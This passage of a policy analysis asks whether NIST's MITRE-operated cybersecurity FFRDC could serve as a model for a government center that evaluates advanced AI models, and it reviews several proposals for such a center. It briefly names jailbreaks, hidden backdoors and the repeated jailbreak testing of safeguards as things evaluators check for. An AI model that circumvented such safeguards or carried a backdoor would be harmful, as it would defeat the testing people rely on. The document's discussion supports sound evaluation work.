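# NIST's cybersecurity research center run by MITRE as a model for an AI evaluation center

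## What the National Cybersecurity FFRDC is, and the AI testing office it is compared with

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, runs a cybersecurity center in Rockville, Maryland. Since 2014, it has paid the nonprofit MITRE to supply engineers and other staff for the center. NIST also has an office that evaluates AI models, in some cases before their developers release them. Some people who want the government to do more of this testing think it should copy the arrangement with MITRE, while others doubt that the arrangement would suit AI testing.

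MITRE's part of the arrangement is legally a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC), called the National Cybersecurity FFRDC (NCF). It supports the similarly named National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which belongs to NIST. Federal employees manage the NCCoE, and the NCF supports their work.

### What an FFRDC is

An FFRDC is a body that a university, nonprofit or company runs for the government under a long-term agreement, to meet a research need that neither government staff nor ordinary contractors can meet as well. The sponsor is the agency that sets it up, signs the agreement and is responsible for its use. The operator is the organization that runs it and employs its staff. NIST sponsors the NCF, and MITRE operates it. In December 2025, MITRE (2025) put the number of FFRDCs at 42 and dated the earliest to 1948. The original ones worked on national security,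 and many still do.

The rules for these centers are in Part 35 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's purchasing rules. NIST set up the NCF under an older wording, *35.017 Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*. President Trump ordered a rewrite of the whole regulation in April 2025, and the new text of Part 35, in the *FAR Overhaul*, for now applies through authorized departures from the old rules. Formal rulemaking has not yet reached Part 35, since the first four proposed rules, as the SBA Office of Advocacy lists them, cover other parts of the regulation. The old and new versions differ little on what an FFRDC is and what it may do.

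A government laboratory is part of an agency and its scientists are federal employees, whereas an FFRDC's researchers work for the operator, which hires, pays and promotes them. The sponsor defines the center's mission, funds it, and must have enough expertise of its own to judge the work.

An FFRDC differs from an ordinary contractor mainly in its access and the restrictions that come with it. The center may see government and supplier data, including sensitive and proprietary information, and may use government employees, buildings and equipment more than a normal contract allows. In return, it must work in the public interest, stay free of organizational conflicts of interest (business ties that could bias its advice) and disclose its affairs fully to the sponsor. It may not use its access to compete with private firms, and it may not bid against them for federal contracts, except contracts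 to run FFRDCs. Its parent organization can still bid for other federal work, which leaves some room for argument about how independent a center is when its parent has wider business interests.

This arrangement is appealing for AI testing because an evaluator may need to see models and methods that a developer guards closely, and the developer has more reason to share them with a body that cannot become a competitor.

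The rules encourage long relationships, on the theory that continuity attracts good staff, but each sponsoring agreement can last no more than five years. Before renewing it, the sponsor must review whether it still needs the center, whether someone else could do the work, and how well and how cheaply the center has done it. The head of the sponsoring agency must then approve the decision to continue or end the sponsorship.

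### NIST, MITRE and the center in Rockville

NIST, founded in 1901, is one of the country's oldest physical science laboratories. It develops measurement methods and standards and has no regulatory power. In February 2012 it founded the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) with the state of Maryland and Montgomery County. The three partners later renewed their agreement for another five years, according to CSIAC, a cybersecurity information center.

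The NCCoE helps businesses protect their data and computer systems. Its staff meet with companies in an industry such as health care or energy, choose a security problem many of them share, and develop an example solution using technology already on the market. They also work with small groups of vendors on problems that cut across industries, which NIST calls "building blocks". The center publishes much of this work as practice guides in NIST's SP 1800 series, which show other organizations how to build the same solution.

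MITRE started in 1958 as an offshoot of a military think tank at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, according to Biometric Update's *Mitre to keep operating NIST’s National Cybersecurity Federally Funded R&D Center*. It now runs six FFRDCs. Besides NIST, their main sponsors are the Defense Department, the Federal Aviation Administration, the Department of Homeland Security, the Department of Health and Human Services, and the Treasury with the Internal Revenue Service. The Commerce Department, which includes NIST, also co-sponsors the Treasury's center.

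NIST published its first public notice of the NCF, *Proposed Establishment of a Federally Funded Research and Development Center* (2013), in the Federal Register on April 22, 2013. It had concluded that no existing FFRDC or contract offered the range of services it wanted. The rules then required three such notices over 90 days, while the rewritten FAR requires at least one, published at least 90 days ahead. NIST asked for comments on the planned scope of work and on any existing public or private capability it should consider instead. In December 2013, NIST released a partial draft of its request for proposals and invited potential operators to an industry day in January 2014.

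On September 24, 2014, NIST announced that MITRE had won the contract. The center was the first FFRDC that NIST had sponsored, and the first in the government devoted solely to the security of information systems. MITRE brought in the University System of Maryland as a partner, with researchers at College Park and Baltimore County, and expected to staff the center with 40 security professionals, according to the university system's *USM, MITRE Partner to Operate New Cybersecurity R&D Center* (2014).

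The contract has a five-year base period and four five-year options, so it can run for 25 years. Each period fits the five-year limit on sponsoring agreements. NIST has extended the contract twice. MITRE (2024) announced on October 29, 2024, that NIST had completed a comprehensive review and renewed the contract through 2029. The 2019 extension is less well documented. HigherGov, a commercial database of federal contracts, lists September 29, 2019, as the original end of the period for placing orders and September 29, 2029, as the current end. MITRE has operated the center without a break since 2014, so NIST must have exercised the first option in or around 2019. The two remaining options would extend the contract to 2039.

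MITRE's work falls into three areas:

- **Research, development, engineering and technical support.** This is the technical core. It includes systems engineering for the NCCoE's projects, relationships with private companies whose resources the center can use, plans for getting industry to adopt better security, and help in training a cybersecurity workforce.
- **Operations management.** NIST called this "program/project management" in 2013. MITRE's staff advise on how to run projects and keep up a detailed knowledge of the NCCoE's programs, so that the center does not lose its memory when people leave.
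- **Facilities management.** MITRE looks after the building and its computer systems. The 2013 notice went as far as custodial work, control of physical access, and maintenance.

These duties are broader and more ordinary than the phrase "research center" suggests. NIST noted in 2013 that FFRDCs can balance control between contractor and government in various ways, and for this one it kept overall management of the NCCoE with federal staff. A copy of the NCF for AI would therefore be a supporting organization under federal managers. An AI laboratory that ran itself with government money would be a different design, even if it had the same legal form.

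### How NIST pays for the work

NIST signed an indefinite-delivery, indefinite-quantity (IDIQ) contract with MITRE instead of giving it a yearly budget. An IDIQ contract sets general terms and a spending ceiling but leaves open how much work the government will buy and when. Part 16 of the *FAR Overhaul* also requires the government to commit to ordering a minimum amount. The government buys each defined piece of work through a task order, which has its own scope, price and dates.

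MITRE's contract has a ceiling of $5 billion over 25 years, which is the most that NIST could order. The first three task orders together came to about $29 million.

NIST planned from the start to use several kinds of pricing, including fixed prices, hourly rates and cost reimbursement. Under a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract, a form of reimbursement common in research, the government pays the contractor's allowable costs plus a fee that the two sides agree on beforehand. The fee does not change with the costs, though the parties may adjust it if the work changes.

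Suppose an agency signs a five-year IDIQ contract with a nonprofit, with a minimum of $100,000 and a ceiling of $50 million. It then issues a task order for a study of hospital networks, with an estimated cost of $2 million and a fixed fee of $100,000. If the study costs $1.8 million, the agency pays $1.9 million. If it costs $2.3 million, and the agency's contracting officer has approved the extra spending, the agency pays $2.4 million. The nonprofit's fee is $100,000 in both cases. The agency has now met the contract's minimum, so it doesn't have to issue more orders, but it may do so up to the ceiling.

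Cost-plus-fixed-fee pricing suits work whose length nobody can predict, which includes much research. Its weakness is that the contractor has little reason to economize and the government carries the risk of an overrun, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Types of Federal Procurement Contracts* (2026). Partly for such reasons, fixed prices are now the default in federal purchasing. Since an executive order of April 2026, the head of a civilian agency must generally approve a written justification for any other kind of contract worth $10 million or more. Research and development contracts are exempt, so the rule would not prevent a new AI center from using the same pricing. A different rule might cause some delay, because the agency's head generally has to determine in writing that one of a few permitted grounds applies before awarding an IDIQ contract of more than $150 million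 to a single operator. One such ground is that only one source is qualified to do the work at a reasonable price.

### The AI testing office and its three names

People compare the NCF with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which, like the NCCoE, is part of NIST.

The AI testing office began as the US AI Safety Institute, founded in 2023 according to the EA Crux Project's wiki entry *US AI Safety Institute*. On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as the advocacy group ARI reported in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). NIST (2025) said that month that President Trump had directed the change and that the office would stay within NIST.

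The third name came with a government-wide change in the term for artificial intelligence. At the end of September 2026, Trump said he would officially rename it "superintelligence", according to IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI ‘superintelligence’* (2026). Talking Points Memo's *Trump’s Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026) connects the change to an executive order from the same month. Terrill's *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (2026) reported that the federal government had adopted the term by November 18, although some experts considered it more aspirational than accurate.

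Judging by the September order and NIST's news list, the office changed its name from "CAISI" to "CAISSI" in the autumn of 2026, most likely between late September and the end of November. NIST's pages do not give the exact day. The news list still uses "CAISI" in an entry on joint work with Britain's AI Security Institute, which appears between NIST's assessment of a Chinese model released in June 2026 and an item about another model, released on August 14. The two newest entries use "CAISSI", and one of them invites comments on a draft guide until February 22, 2027.

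The office's work changed much less than its name. NIST's current page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, describes it as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and joint research on commercial systems. SSTI, a nonprofit that follows technology policy, reported the same role for CAISI in 2025. The first duty listed, on guidelines and voluntary standards for security, is also nearly word for word the same, except that "SI" replaces "AI" and NIST's Information Technology Laboratory is no longer named.

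CAISSI's evaluation duties matter most for the comparison with the NCF. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests of capabilities that could threaten national security, focusing on cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. It assesses both American and adversaries' systems, and checks the adversaries' systems for security flaws, backdoors and foreign influence. It also develops test methods with the defense, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies. It is also supposed to argue against foreign rules that the government considers burdensome to American technology, a task that suits a government office better than a contractor.

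The office tests some models before their release, and did so jointly with its British counterpart while it was still the US AI Safety Institute. It has also evaluated models that anyone can download, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. The office already uses outside help and has signed a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) with the nonprofit OpenMined. Under a CRADA, an outside organization works with a federal laboratory, usually without being paid by the laboratory.

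There are three main positions on where more of this work should go. The first is that the Commerce Department should sponsor a new FFRDC, patterned on the NCF, to evaluate advanced AI models. The second is that the government should give the work to research centers it already funds. The third is that testing should stay in CAISI, which would grow and buy outside help when needed.

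## The case for a new AI research center on the same pattern

Supporters of a new AI center now use much of the argument that NIST made for the NCF before it hired MITRE. NIST published that argument in the Federal Register in January 2014, in a reply to comments on its three earlier notices. It said that profit-seeking firms would be less objective than the operator of an FFRDC, that the operator might see the intellectual property of competing companies, and that none of the 40 existing FFRDCs suited the work.

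### NIST's argument for the cybersecurity center

NIST heard from 46 commenters. Three comments opposed the new center, and two more opposed government spending in general. Forty-three commenters sent 73 questions and remarks, mostly about how the purchase would work. The small number of objections is weak evidence of support, since many of the people asking about the purchase presumably hoped to win some of the work.

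Two commenters wrote that hundreds of private firms could do what NIST wanted. NIST agreed that the private sector had plenty of skill, but said that the NCCoE depends on engineers from companies, universities and agencies working together, and that a firm seeking profit and future business would be a less objective host. Two commenters also thought that ordinary contract terms could deal with conflicts of interest, for instance by requiring a firm to sell the part of its business that caused the conflict. NIST answered that the rules for FFRDCs prevent such conflicts.

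NIST was mostly right about this. If a company that sells firewalls ran the center, it would see its rivals' products up close and help decide which ones went into a practice guide. Even if its contract barred it from using what it learned, the rivals would have good reason to hold back. The company could solve the problem by selling its firewall business, but few firms would give up a product line to win a support contract.

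NIST claimed that the operator of its federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) would not seek profit or competitive advantage, but the rules for FFRDCs do not guarantee that. They allow an industrial firm to run an FFRDC and the sponsor to pay a fee, and they leave the parent organization free to compete for other federal work. NIST also did not show that an FFRDC was the only option. A university or nonprofit with nothing to sell could accept similar restrictions under an ordinary contract, though it would not get an FFRDC's special access to government data and facilities.

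NIST's reply about existing centers is weaker. One commenter complained that NIST had not shown it needed a new FFRDC. NIST answered that it had reviewed all 40 existing FFRDCs and found only one with cybersecurity in its mission and vision statement, the Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a Defense Department center at Carnegie Mellon University. NIST judged SEI's mission and its staff's focus too narrow for a program meant to get industry to adopt products already on the market.

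NIST searched the mission statements of existing centers, which is a crude way to find out who can do a job. MITRE, the eventual winner, had been running an FFRDC for the Department of Homeland Security since 2009, but NIST did not consider the abilities of MITRE's staff in this search. NIST established only that no existing center had the right mission. It still had to choose between writing a new mission for an existing center and creating a new center, and it did not compare these options in the notice.

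Another commenter warned that the center would expose NIST to runaway costs and to criticism from Congress. NIST replied that it would open the main contract to as much competition as practicable, and would negotiate the cost and terms of every task order before work began. This only partly answers the objection, because companies compete once, at the start, and NIST can then place orders with a single supplier for up to 25 years. NIST can refuse a bad price when it negotiates an order, but it has no rival offer to compare the price with. Under cost reimbursement, the negotiated price is also only an estimate.

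NIST answered two further objections by pointing to its draft request for proposals. Two commenters had said that the center's purpose was unclear, which a fuller description of the work could fix. One commenter had said that a request for information or a draft request for proposals would bring responses from many qualified private firms. The draft did not answer this second objection, because it invited organizations to run an FFRDC and so could not show whether ordinary contractors would have done just as well.

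### The advisory committee's proposal of 2023

Nine years later, the National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC), which advises the president, made a similar argument about AI testing. In October 2023, its *Creating Institutional Structures to Support Safer AI Systems* recommended an "AI Lead Rapid Response Team" (ALRT). The team would catalog AI incidents, record vulnerabilities, test models and recommend fixes, and it would handle both classified and public work. The Commerce Department would be the lead sponsor, with support from agencies such as the Defense or Energy departments.

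The committee preferred an FFRDC for reasons close to NIST's: the work was a government mission that needed specialized skills, and companies might have to share proprietary information in a setting they trusted. But it did not ask for a new center, because it wanted to move fast and spend existing money, and it thought several FFRDCs already had the mission and ability to help. Its precedent was the Computer Emergency Response Team, which the Pentagon's research agency DARPA placed inside the then-new SEI in the 1980s. That team had basic capabilities within several months, whereas NIST took 17 months just to get from its first notice to a contract for the NCF.

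The government seems never to have set up ALRT, but other bodies took on parts of the job. NIST announced a consortium on AI safety in a notice dated November 2, 2023. It grew to more than 280 organizations working on guidelines and standards for AI measurement, according to the NIST (2026) notice that renamed it the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium. The US AI Safety Institute also set up a taskforce on national security testing, with experts from Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health (Department of Commerce, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*). The taskforce comes closest to what the committee wanted, since it brings several agencies together to work on testing models. Neither body is an FFRDC, and there is no sign that either came from the committee's advice.

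### The National AI Laboratory

The fullest proposal for a new center is *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, a memo from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a nonprofit that publishes policy ideas on science and technology. The memo calls for Commerce to sponsor an FFRDC called the National AI Laboratory (NAIL) and have it running within two years. It builds on the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 and probably dates from the second half of that year, because it uses purchasing rules that Commerce replaced in December.

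NAIL would study how to measure and evaluate AI models, develop the methods behind international standards, look for security risks in American and foreign models, and advise Commerce on exports, export controls and trade talks. FAS wants evaluations that predict how a model will perform on real tasks, which many tests do poorly. The security risks include hidden backdoors, leaks of sensitive data, and "jailbreaks", prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Staff would also check whether a model gives out dangerous information, such as help with biological weapons. Much of this work needs no classified material, but some staff would need security clearances.

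FAS proposes doing long-term research and quick evaluations in the same organization. It thinks nobody yet understands AI models well enough to evaluate them with routine procedures, and that hard research problems would attract better staff. The same staff could then test new models regularly and respond when something urgent came up.

FAS's main argument in the memo is that Commerce needs more capacity. By FAS's count, nearly two-fifths of the Action Plan's recommendations involve the department, and federal hiring rules and pay limits make it hard to recruit people to carry them out. An FFRDC's operator can hire outside those rules. NIST's emphasis in 2014 was different. FAS mentions that an FFRDC would be independent of commercial interests, but it says little about whether AI developers would trust the laboratory with their secrets and doesn't explain how NAIL would get access to unreleased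 models. For pre-release testing, trust is the more valuable half of NIST's 2014 argument, and the memo would be stronger if it included it.

FAS describes two possible sizes for the center. The small version, the Testbed for AI Competitiveness and Knowledge (TACK), would have dozens of researchers and support staff and cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year, roughly the scale of the NCF. It could not cover everything on the list, but it would show whether the idea worked. FAS gives no budget for the full version but points to SEI, with about 700 staff and $130 million a year.

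SEI's figures work out to about $186,000 per person for salaries, buildings, equipment and everything else. That looks low for a laboratory that would compete with AI companies for staff and need a lot of computing power. FAS expects computing to cost millions of dollars a year, depending on the size of the effort. To limit this cost, FAS would have NAIL experiment mostly on models trained by others, since training one on an industrial scale can cost hundreds of millions. NAIL might still train small models for research.

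FAS describes TACK as the faster option, and TACK could certainly hire its first few dozen people sooner than a laboratory could fill 700 posts. But the legal steps are the same for an FFRDC of any size, and the NCF, which FAS ranks as the fourth smallest, did not complete them quickly.

CAISSI, which was still called CAISI when FAS wrote, would oversee the laboratory and coordinate standards and technical policy inside the government. FAS also supports a separate NIST foundation, which would raise private money and run fellowships. FAS wants CAISSI and NAIL to exchange information often, and even staff, but it also wants the laboratory to have a good deal of freedom. It cites a panel of experts convened by the Institute for Defense Analyses, who thought the best sponsors decide what research should achieve and let the laboratory decide how to do it.

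This is quite different from the NCF, where MITRE's role is to support federal managers. FAS borrows the NCF's legal form, rough size and timetable, but its model of a good working relationship is NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which Caltech manages. NASA sets strategic goals, and the laboratory can propose its own missions. The Mars rovers show that such an arrangement can produce excellent engineering, but they are weak evidence of how a small support center for NIST would handle AI evaluation.

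FAS acknowledges problems at other FFRDCs. The Energy Department tightened its oversight after concerns about how it managed its centers, then faced complaints about micromanagement and lost flexibility. Critics have also faulted agencies for renewing FFRDC contracts without much transparency or without properly considering alternatives, and some centers have drifted beyond their original missions. In response, the memo proposes close ties between NAIL and CAISSI, which might help with the drift, but it doesn't propose a remedy for weak renewal reviews.

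### The legal conditions for creating a center

FAS worked from the older rule, *35.017-2 Establishing or changing an FFRDC*, which lists ten conditions. Commerce now follows the rewritten version, which it adopted on December 19, 2025, through its *Class Deviation from the Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2025). The new text keeps all ten conditions with small changes. The government is moving to make it permanent. A second set of proposed rules, published on September 18, 2026, includes Part 35, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026). Comments closed on October 19, and the government has given no date for a final rule.

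Four of the conditions are mostly formalities. Commerce would have to publish its intention and ask for comments, notify the White House science office, keep the center out of mass production, and get the agency head's approval. FAS describes the old procedure, which required three notices. Requiring only one now saves paperwork but hardly any time, since the 90-day wait remains.

FAS's two-year target is plausible given past experience, though one precedent it cites is not a close match. That precedent is a Homeland Security center that took 12 to 18 months to go from notice to full operation. The department had a head start because Congress had already authorized it to create FFRDCs and the center succeeded an earlier one. NIST's experience with the NCF is the better guide for Commerce.

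The rule requires the government to have enough expertise to judge the work, and FAS says CAISSI would provide it. This is in tension with FAS's argument elsewhere in the memo that Commerce cannot hire enough AI experts. Both claims can be true, because judging research takes fewer people than doing it, but CAISSI would need some of the same scarce specialists that NAIL was recruiting, and NAIL could offer them better terms. The rule also requires the government to judge the work objectively. Regular staff exchanges would help CAISSI understand the laboratory's work, but they would also make it harder for CAISSI's staff to give a former colleague's project a bad review.

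The sponsor must keep funding reasonably continuous. FAS says only that this may take continuing help from the congressional committees that control spending. Commerce cannot promise what Congress will appropriate, and a contract like MITRE's would not help much because it guarantees only a minimum order. A small center would be easier to protect from cuts than a full laboratory, which is one of the better reasons to begin with TACK.

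The center must be an autonomous organization or a separate unit of a larger one, and it must meet the usual requirements for an FFRDC, including having no organizational conflicts of interest. FAS says that many universities and nonprofits have relevant expertise, including nonprofits devoted to AI measurement, and that Commerce and NIST would have to pick one. It doesn't name a candidate or suggest a test for conflicts of interest. An operator that took research money or free computing from an AI developer, for example, would have a conflict when evaluating that developer's models.

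FAS points out that some of the best researchers hold shares in AI companies, which complicates hiring them into the government. Employing them through a contractor might get around the civil service rules, but they would still have a stake in the results. The FAR's condition covers the organization's conflicts of interest, not its employees', so Commerce would have to address the employees' conflicts in the sponsoring agreement or the contract.

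**Control of costs.** The sponsor must have controls to keep its costs reasonable. The memo lists what the budget would have to cover, from research staff to computer chips, but it doesn't say how Commerce would check the bills. Commerce could copy NIST's method of negotiating each task order, which has the weaknesses already described. Costs would be harder to control for the open-ended research that FAS wants, because it is difficult to determine a reasonable price in advance.

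The center needs a purpose clear enough to show which work belongs there and which belongs elsewhere. FAS describes NAIL's tasks in detail, but they range from basic research on AI models to trade negotiations, purchasing guidelines for federal agencies and workforce training. It is hard to think of an AI task at Commerce that this list would exclude. Two commenters found the NCF's purpose unclear, even though NIST's plan for it was considerably narrower than FAS's plan for NAIL. A center that only evaluated advanced models would meet this condition more easily.

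The sponsor must verify that existing sources cannot effectively meet the need. The whole proposal depends on this condition, and FAS considers the likely alternatives. SEI knows a lot about building AI systems, but it works on defense. National laboratories such as Los Alamos and Lawrence Berkeley mainly use AI to speed up scientific discovery. Companies and universities do only some of the research, and FAS thinks the government needs experts who can act in the public interest. FAS argues that the NCF focuses on security needs and "not on general model evaluation".

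That description fits the NCF's mission. NIST has also put $20 million into two AI centers with MITRE, but it says their purpose is to apply AI in manufacturing and in protecting critical infrastructure. But security is a large part of what NAIL would do and of the testing that CAISSI already leads, so the line between security work and general evaluation does not separate the NCF from NAIL very well. FAS partly acknowledges this when it writes that Commerce would have to define their scopes carefully.

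NIST itself is another existing source. *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the program started in July 2026. NIST will supply common datasets and scoring methods while keeping the evaluation data out of reach of model training, according to CDO Magazine. This is close to the standardized measurement that FAS puts first among NAIL's topics. NIST may not have the staff to do such work on the scale FAS has in mind, but Commerce would have to explain why enlarging its own program was not enough.

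The weakest point in FAS's answer, which also weakened NIST's in 2014, is that it compares missions, when the test under the rule is whether other sources could effectively meet the need. An existing center with the right people could take on a new mission. The FAR allows a sponsor to change an FFRDC's basic purpose if it meets the same ten conditions that apply to creating a new center. To justify NAIL, Commerce would need to show that SEI, the national laboratories and MITRE's centers could not do the work even if their sponsors allowed it.

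## The case for giving AI work to research centers that already exist

SEI is one of four existing centers that Mingyan Liu would use to test advanced AI models. Liu published the proposal on October 9, 2026, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). FAS has now published one plan for a new center and another for using existing ones. NIST had already tried something similar in late 2025, when it ordered about $20 million of AI work from MITRE under the NCF contract.

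### Existing centers as outside assessors

Liu's proposal would change how the government carries out Executive Order 14409, which President Trump issued in June 2026. The order calls for classified tests of what AI models can do in cyber operations. A model that passes a secret threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and the government asks its developer for up to 30 days of access before other trusted partners receive the model. Developers take part voluntarily, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

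The Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security departments develop the tests, with the National Security Agency (NSA) acting for the Defense Department. According to the think tank IAPS, NSA's director then decides which models are covered, after consulting White House officials and other agencies.

Liu objects that NSA helps set the standard and then decides who meets it, with no outside experts to catch its mistakes. NSA could delay a harmless model or let a dangerous one through without safeguards. Developers also can't see the classified tests or check that the government applies them equally to every company, so they have less reason to volunteer.

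Liu proposes that the Defense Department give the testing to FFRDCs it already sponsors. Besides SEI, Liu names MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, but not the NCF.

Under this plan, a developer would volunteer a model, the Defense Department would issue a task order to one of the centers, and the developer would give that center access directly. The center would run the tests on isolated computers. It might check whether the model can find and exploit security flaws, and whether its safeguards hold up against repeated jailbreaks. For each standard, the center would report to its sponsor that the model exceeds the threshold, that it does not, or that the result is undetermined. NSA's director would still make the final decision and could presumably overrule the center. Because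 the report would be classified, outsiders might never find out if that happened.

Liu argues that the centers have no stake in the result because their sponsors fund them and their sponsoring agreements restrict outside work, so AI developers cannot pay them. The argument is good but overstated. Under the federal rules, each sponsoring agreement determines whether a center may take outside work and from whom, so the Defense Department would have to check all four agreements. It would also have to check the parent organizations, which have more freedom than the centers.

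The argument is less helpful with NSA's double role, the problem Liu set out to solve. NSA is part of the Defense Department, which sponsors all four centers. A center that often contradicted NSA would be contradicting part of the organization that funds it and decides whether to renew its agreement. Liu admits that the centers are "not perfectly insulated" but considers them a significant improvement on the present arrangement. That seems right, since a written assessment from engineers outside NSA would at least make an error easier to notice.

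Liu offers two precedents. One is FedRAMP, the federal program for approving cloud computing services, in which outside assessors test a service's security and agency officials decide whether to accept the risk. The other is SEI's work on the Defense Department's cybersecurity certification for its contractors. FedRAMP is the closer match because SEI helped design the certification and its assessment standards, while in Liu's plan the government would continue to set standards and the centers would only test against them.

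Liu concedes that an extra assessor would take time and money. The memo calls this manageable because the centers already have Defense Department contracts, secure facilities and technical staff. It doesn't estimate the delay, which is a serious omission when the government has at most 30 days with a model.

Liu estimates that the plan would cost $30 million to $75 million in the first year, for facilities, hiring and computing, and $20 million to $50 million a year after that. Liu offers these figures as a starting point until the Defense Department makes a formal estimate, and suggests a smaller one-year pilot if the full amount isn't available. The plan would also need 38 to 58 staff-years, an estimate Liu calls very general and hypothetical. This includes 20 to 30 staff-years to run 15 to 30 evaluations a year, 12 to 18 to build secure computing systems, and 6 to 10 to write reports.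 Congress limits the Defense Department to 6,053 staff-years of such work annually, so the plan would use less than 1% of that limit.

These numbers weaken the claim that the centers are ready to start, since nearly a third of the staff time would go to building systems for the tests. Using existing centers would probably save mostly time rather than money, because FAS estimated that the small version of its new laboratory would cost about the same, a few tens of millions of dollars a year.

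The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has raised concerns about FFRDCs, including noncompetitive contracts, mission creep and oversight failures. Liu replies that these are problems of governance and cost that do little to reduce the centers' technical ability. But Liu's main reason for using the centers is to make the process more credible, and weak oversight would damage that credibility even if the engineering were excellent.

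The best argument for Liu's plan is that the centers suit this job. NIST rejected SEI in 2014 because SEI's mission was too narrow, and FAS's earlier memo passed over SEI because it works on defense. But a defense background is an advantage for classified tests of hacking ability. Liu also doubts that NIST's AI testing office could replace the centers, because its budget is small and the order keeps authority with national security agencies. None of this helps much in deciding who should test models for other dangers, such as help with biological weapons, or for how well they do ordinary work.

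Liu also had to design the plan without seeing the process it would change. The White House announced on August 3 that its voluntary testing framework was final, but it did not release the document or the measures it would use, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). The administration had still not published the framework in mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). The agencies may already be getting outside technical help that Liu could not have known about.

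### The two AI centers that NIST ordered from MITRE

The closest real test of using an existing center began before Liu wrote. On December 22, 2025, NIST announced two "AI Economic Security Centers", one for manufacturing productivity and one for protecting critical infrastructure from cyberattacks. MITRE operates both, and MITRE (2025) described them as building on its work at the NCF. Despite their names, neither appears to be a separate FFRDC. Each is a one-year task order under the NCF contract.

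Both orders had started well before the announcement. The details of the manufacturing and critical infrastructure orders come from separate HigherGov (2025) entries.

| | Manufacturing | Critical infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Value | $9,895,000 | $9,885,000 |
| Start | September 30, 2025 | October 30, 2025 |
| End | September 29, 2026 | October 29, 2026 |
| Main place of work | McLean, Virginia | Rockville, Maryland |
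| Estimated full-time staff | 52 | 52 |
| Main purpose | Raise factory output with AI agents and robots | Detect and stop cyberattacks with AI agents |

NIST chose cost-plus-fixed-fee pricing for both orders and committed the full amount at the start. Neither order came with an option for a second year.

The manufacturing center is supposed to help American companies make high-value products at competitive cost, using robots and other autonomous systems that people supervise. Its one publicly described project concerns drones for civilian and military use. The goal is to use AI to increase production capacity tenfold in two years.

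The critical infrastructure center is developing AI agents that detect cyberattacks and repair the damage very quickly. It covers power grids, telephone and data networks, water treatment, finance and health care. MITRE said the center would also predict failures and search large amounts of data for new risks. For both centers, MITRE planned to use its AI laboratory, the Federal AI Sandbox (a computing facility), and its public tools for describing and simulating cyberattacks.

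In August 2026 both efforts became part of the Genesis Mission, a White House program meant to use AI to double the productivity of American scientists and engineers within ten years. NIST signed an agreement with the Energy Department's Office of Science and said it would carry out two of its contributions through the MITRE centers. It did not announce any new money for the centers.

There are few results to judge so far. In March 2026, about six months after the manufacturing order began, NIST (2026) told its advisory committee that pilot projects in cybersecurity and manufacturing were still "being designed". The presentation did not name the MITRE centers, but it probably referred to their work. By August the manufacturing center had launched its drone project, while NIST still described the cybersecurity work mostly in the future tense. The same month, MITRE's *Activating the National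 Vision for Science* (2026) described the centers' aims but reported no results. That is not a serious failing for research less than a year old, but a one-year order leaves little time to design a pilot, run it and learn much from it.

It isn't clear whether NIST extended the orders when they ended in the autumn of 2026, because HigherGov's entries date from late 2025. NIST evidently expected the work to continue, since in August it called both projects "two-year sprints". Brian Abe, who manages MITRE's national cybersecurity division, wanted the centers to have an exponential impact within three years, according to CyberScoop's *NIST, MITRE announce $20 million research effort on AI cybersecurity*. Either timetable would have required NIST to extend the orders or issue new ones. If it did neither, the drone project ended long before its two-year target.

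### How much of this work is evaluation

Most of the centers' work seems to be applying AI in industry. NIST said in its announcement that the centers would develop "technology evaluations" and technical advances to deal with adversaries' use of AI and the risks of insecure AI. But almost everything else NIST and MITRE have said about the centers concerns building AI tools and getting companies to use them. A NIST spokesperson told Cybersecurity Dive that the agency would concentrate on joint development and pilot testing that could lead to significant adoption.

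A pilot does involve some evaluation. Engineers who put an AI agent in charge of defending a water plant need to know whether it catches attacks, how often it raises false alarms, and whether an attacker could turn it against the plant. These questions are about one tool in one setting, whereas NIST's AI testing office and its partners study what a general-purpose model could help a criminal or a hostile government do, often before the model is released to the public.

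NIST kept the two kinds of work apart. Its announcement of the MITRE centers described CAISI as leading evaluations of American and adversaries' systems. In March 2026 it listed model testing under CAISI and its own Information Technology Laboratory, and put the cybersecurity and manufacturing pilots under "stakeholder engagement". NIST has not published a breakdown of the $20 million, so the share for evaluation is unknown, though probably small. Nothing suggests that MITRE's staff at the two centers test unreleased models.

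The orders are therefore good evidence that NIST can buy AI work quickly through an existing center. NIST did not use them to test whether such a center can evaluate the most advanced models, so they are poor evidence of that ability. MITRE may well have it. Its chief executive, Mark Peters, lists independent testing and evaluation among its main strengths.

Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio criticized the centers, telling CyberScoop that technologists too often build such centers for each other and leave out the people who run power grids and water systems. An AI evaluation center would need those people too, because the quality of a test of whether a model could help shut down a power grid depends on how well the testers understand power grids.

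### Whether the work fits a cybersecurity contract

The critical infrastructure order fits easily within the NCF contract, because defending industries with AI agents is a newer version of the work the NCCoE has always done.

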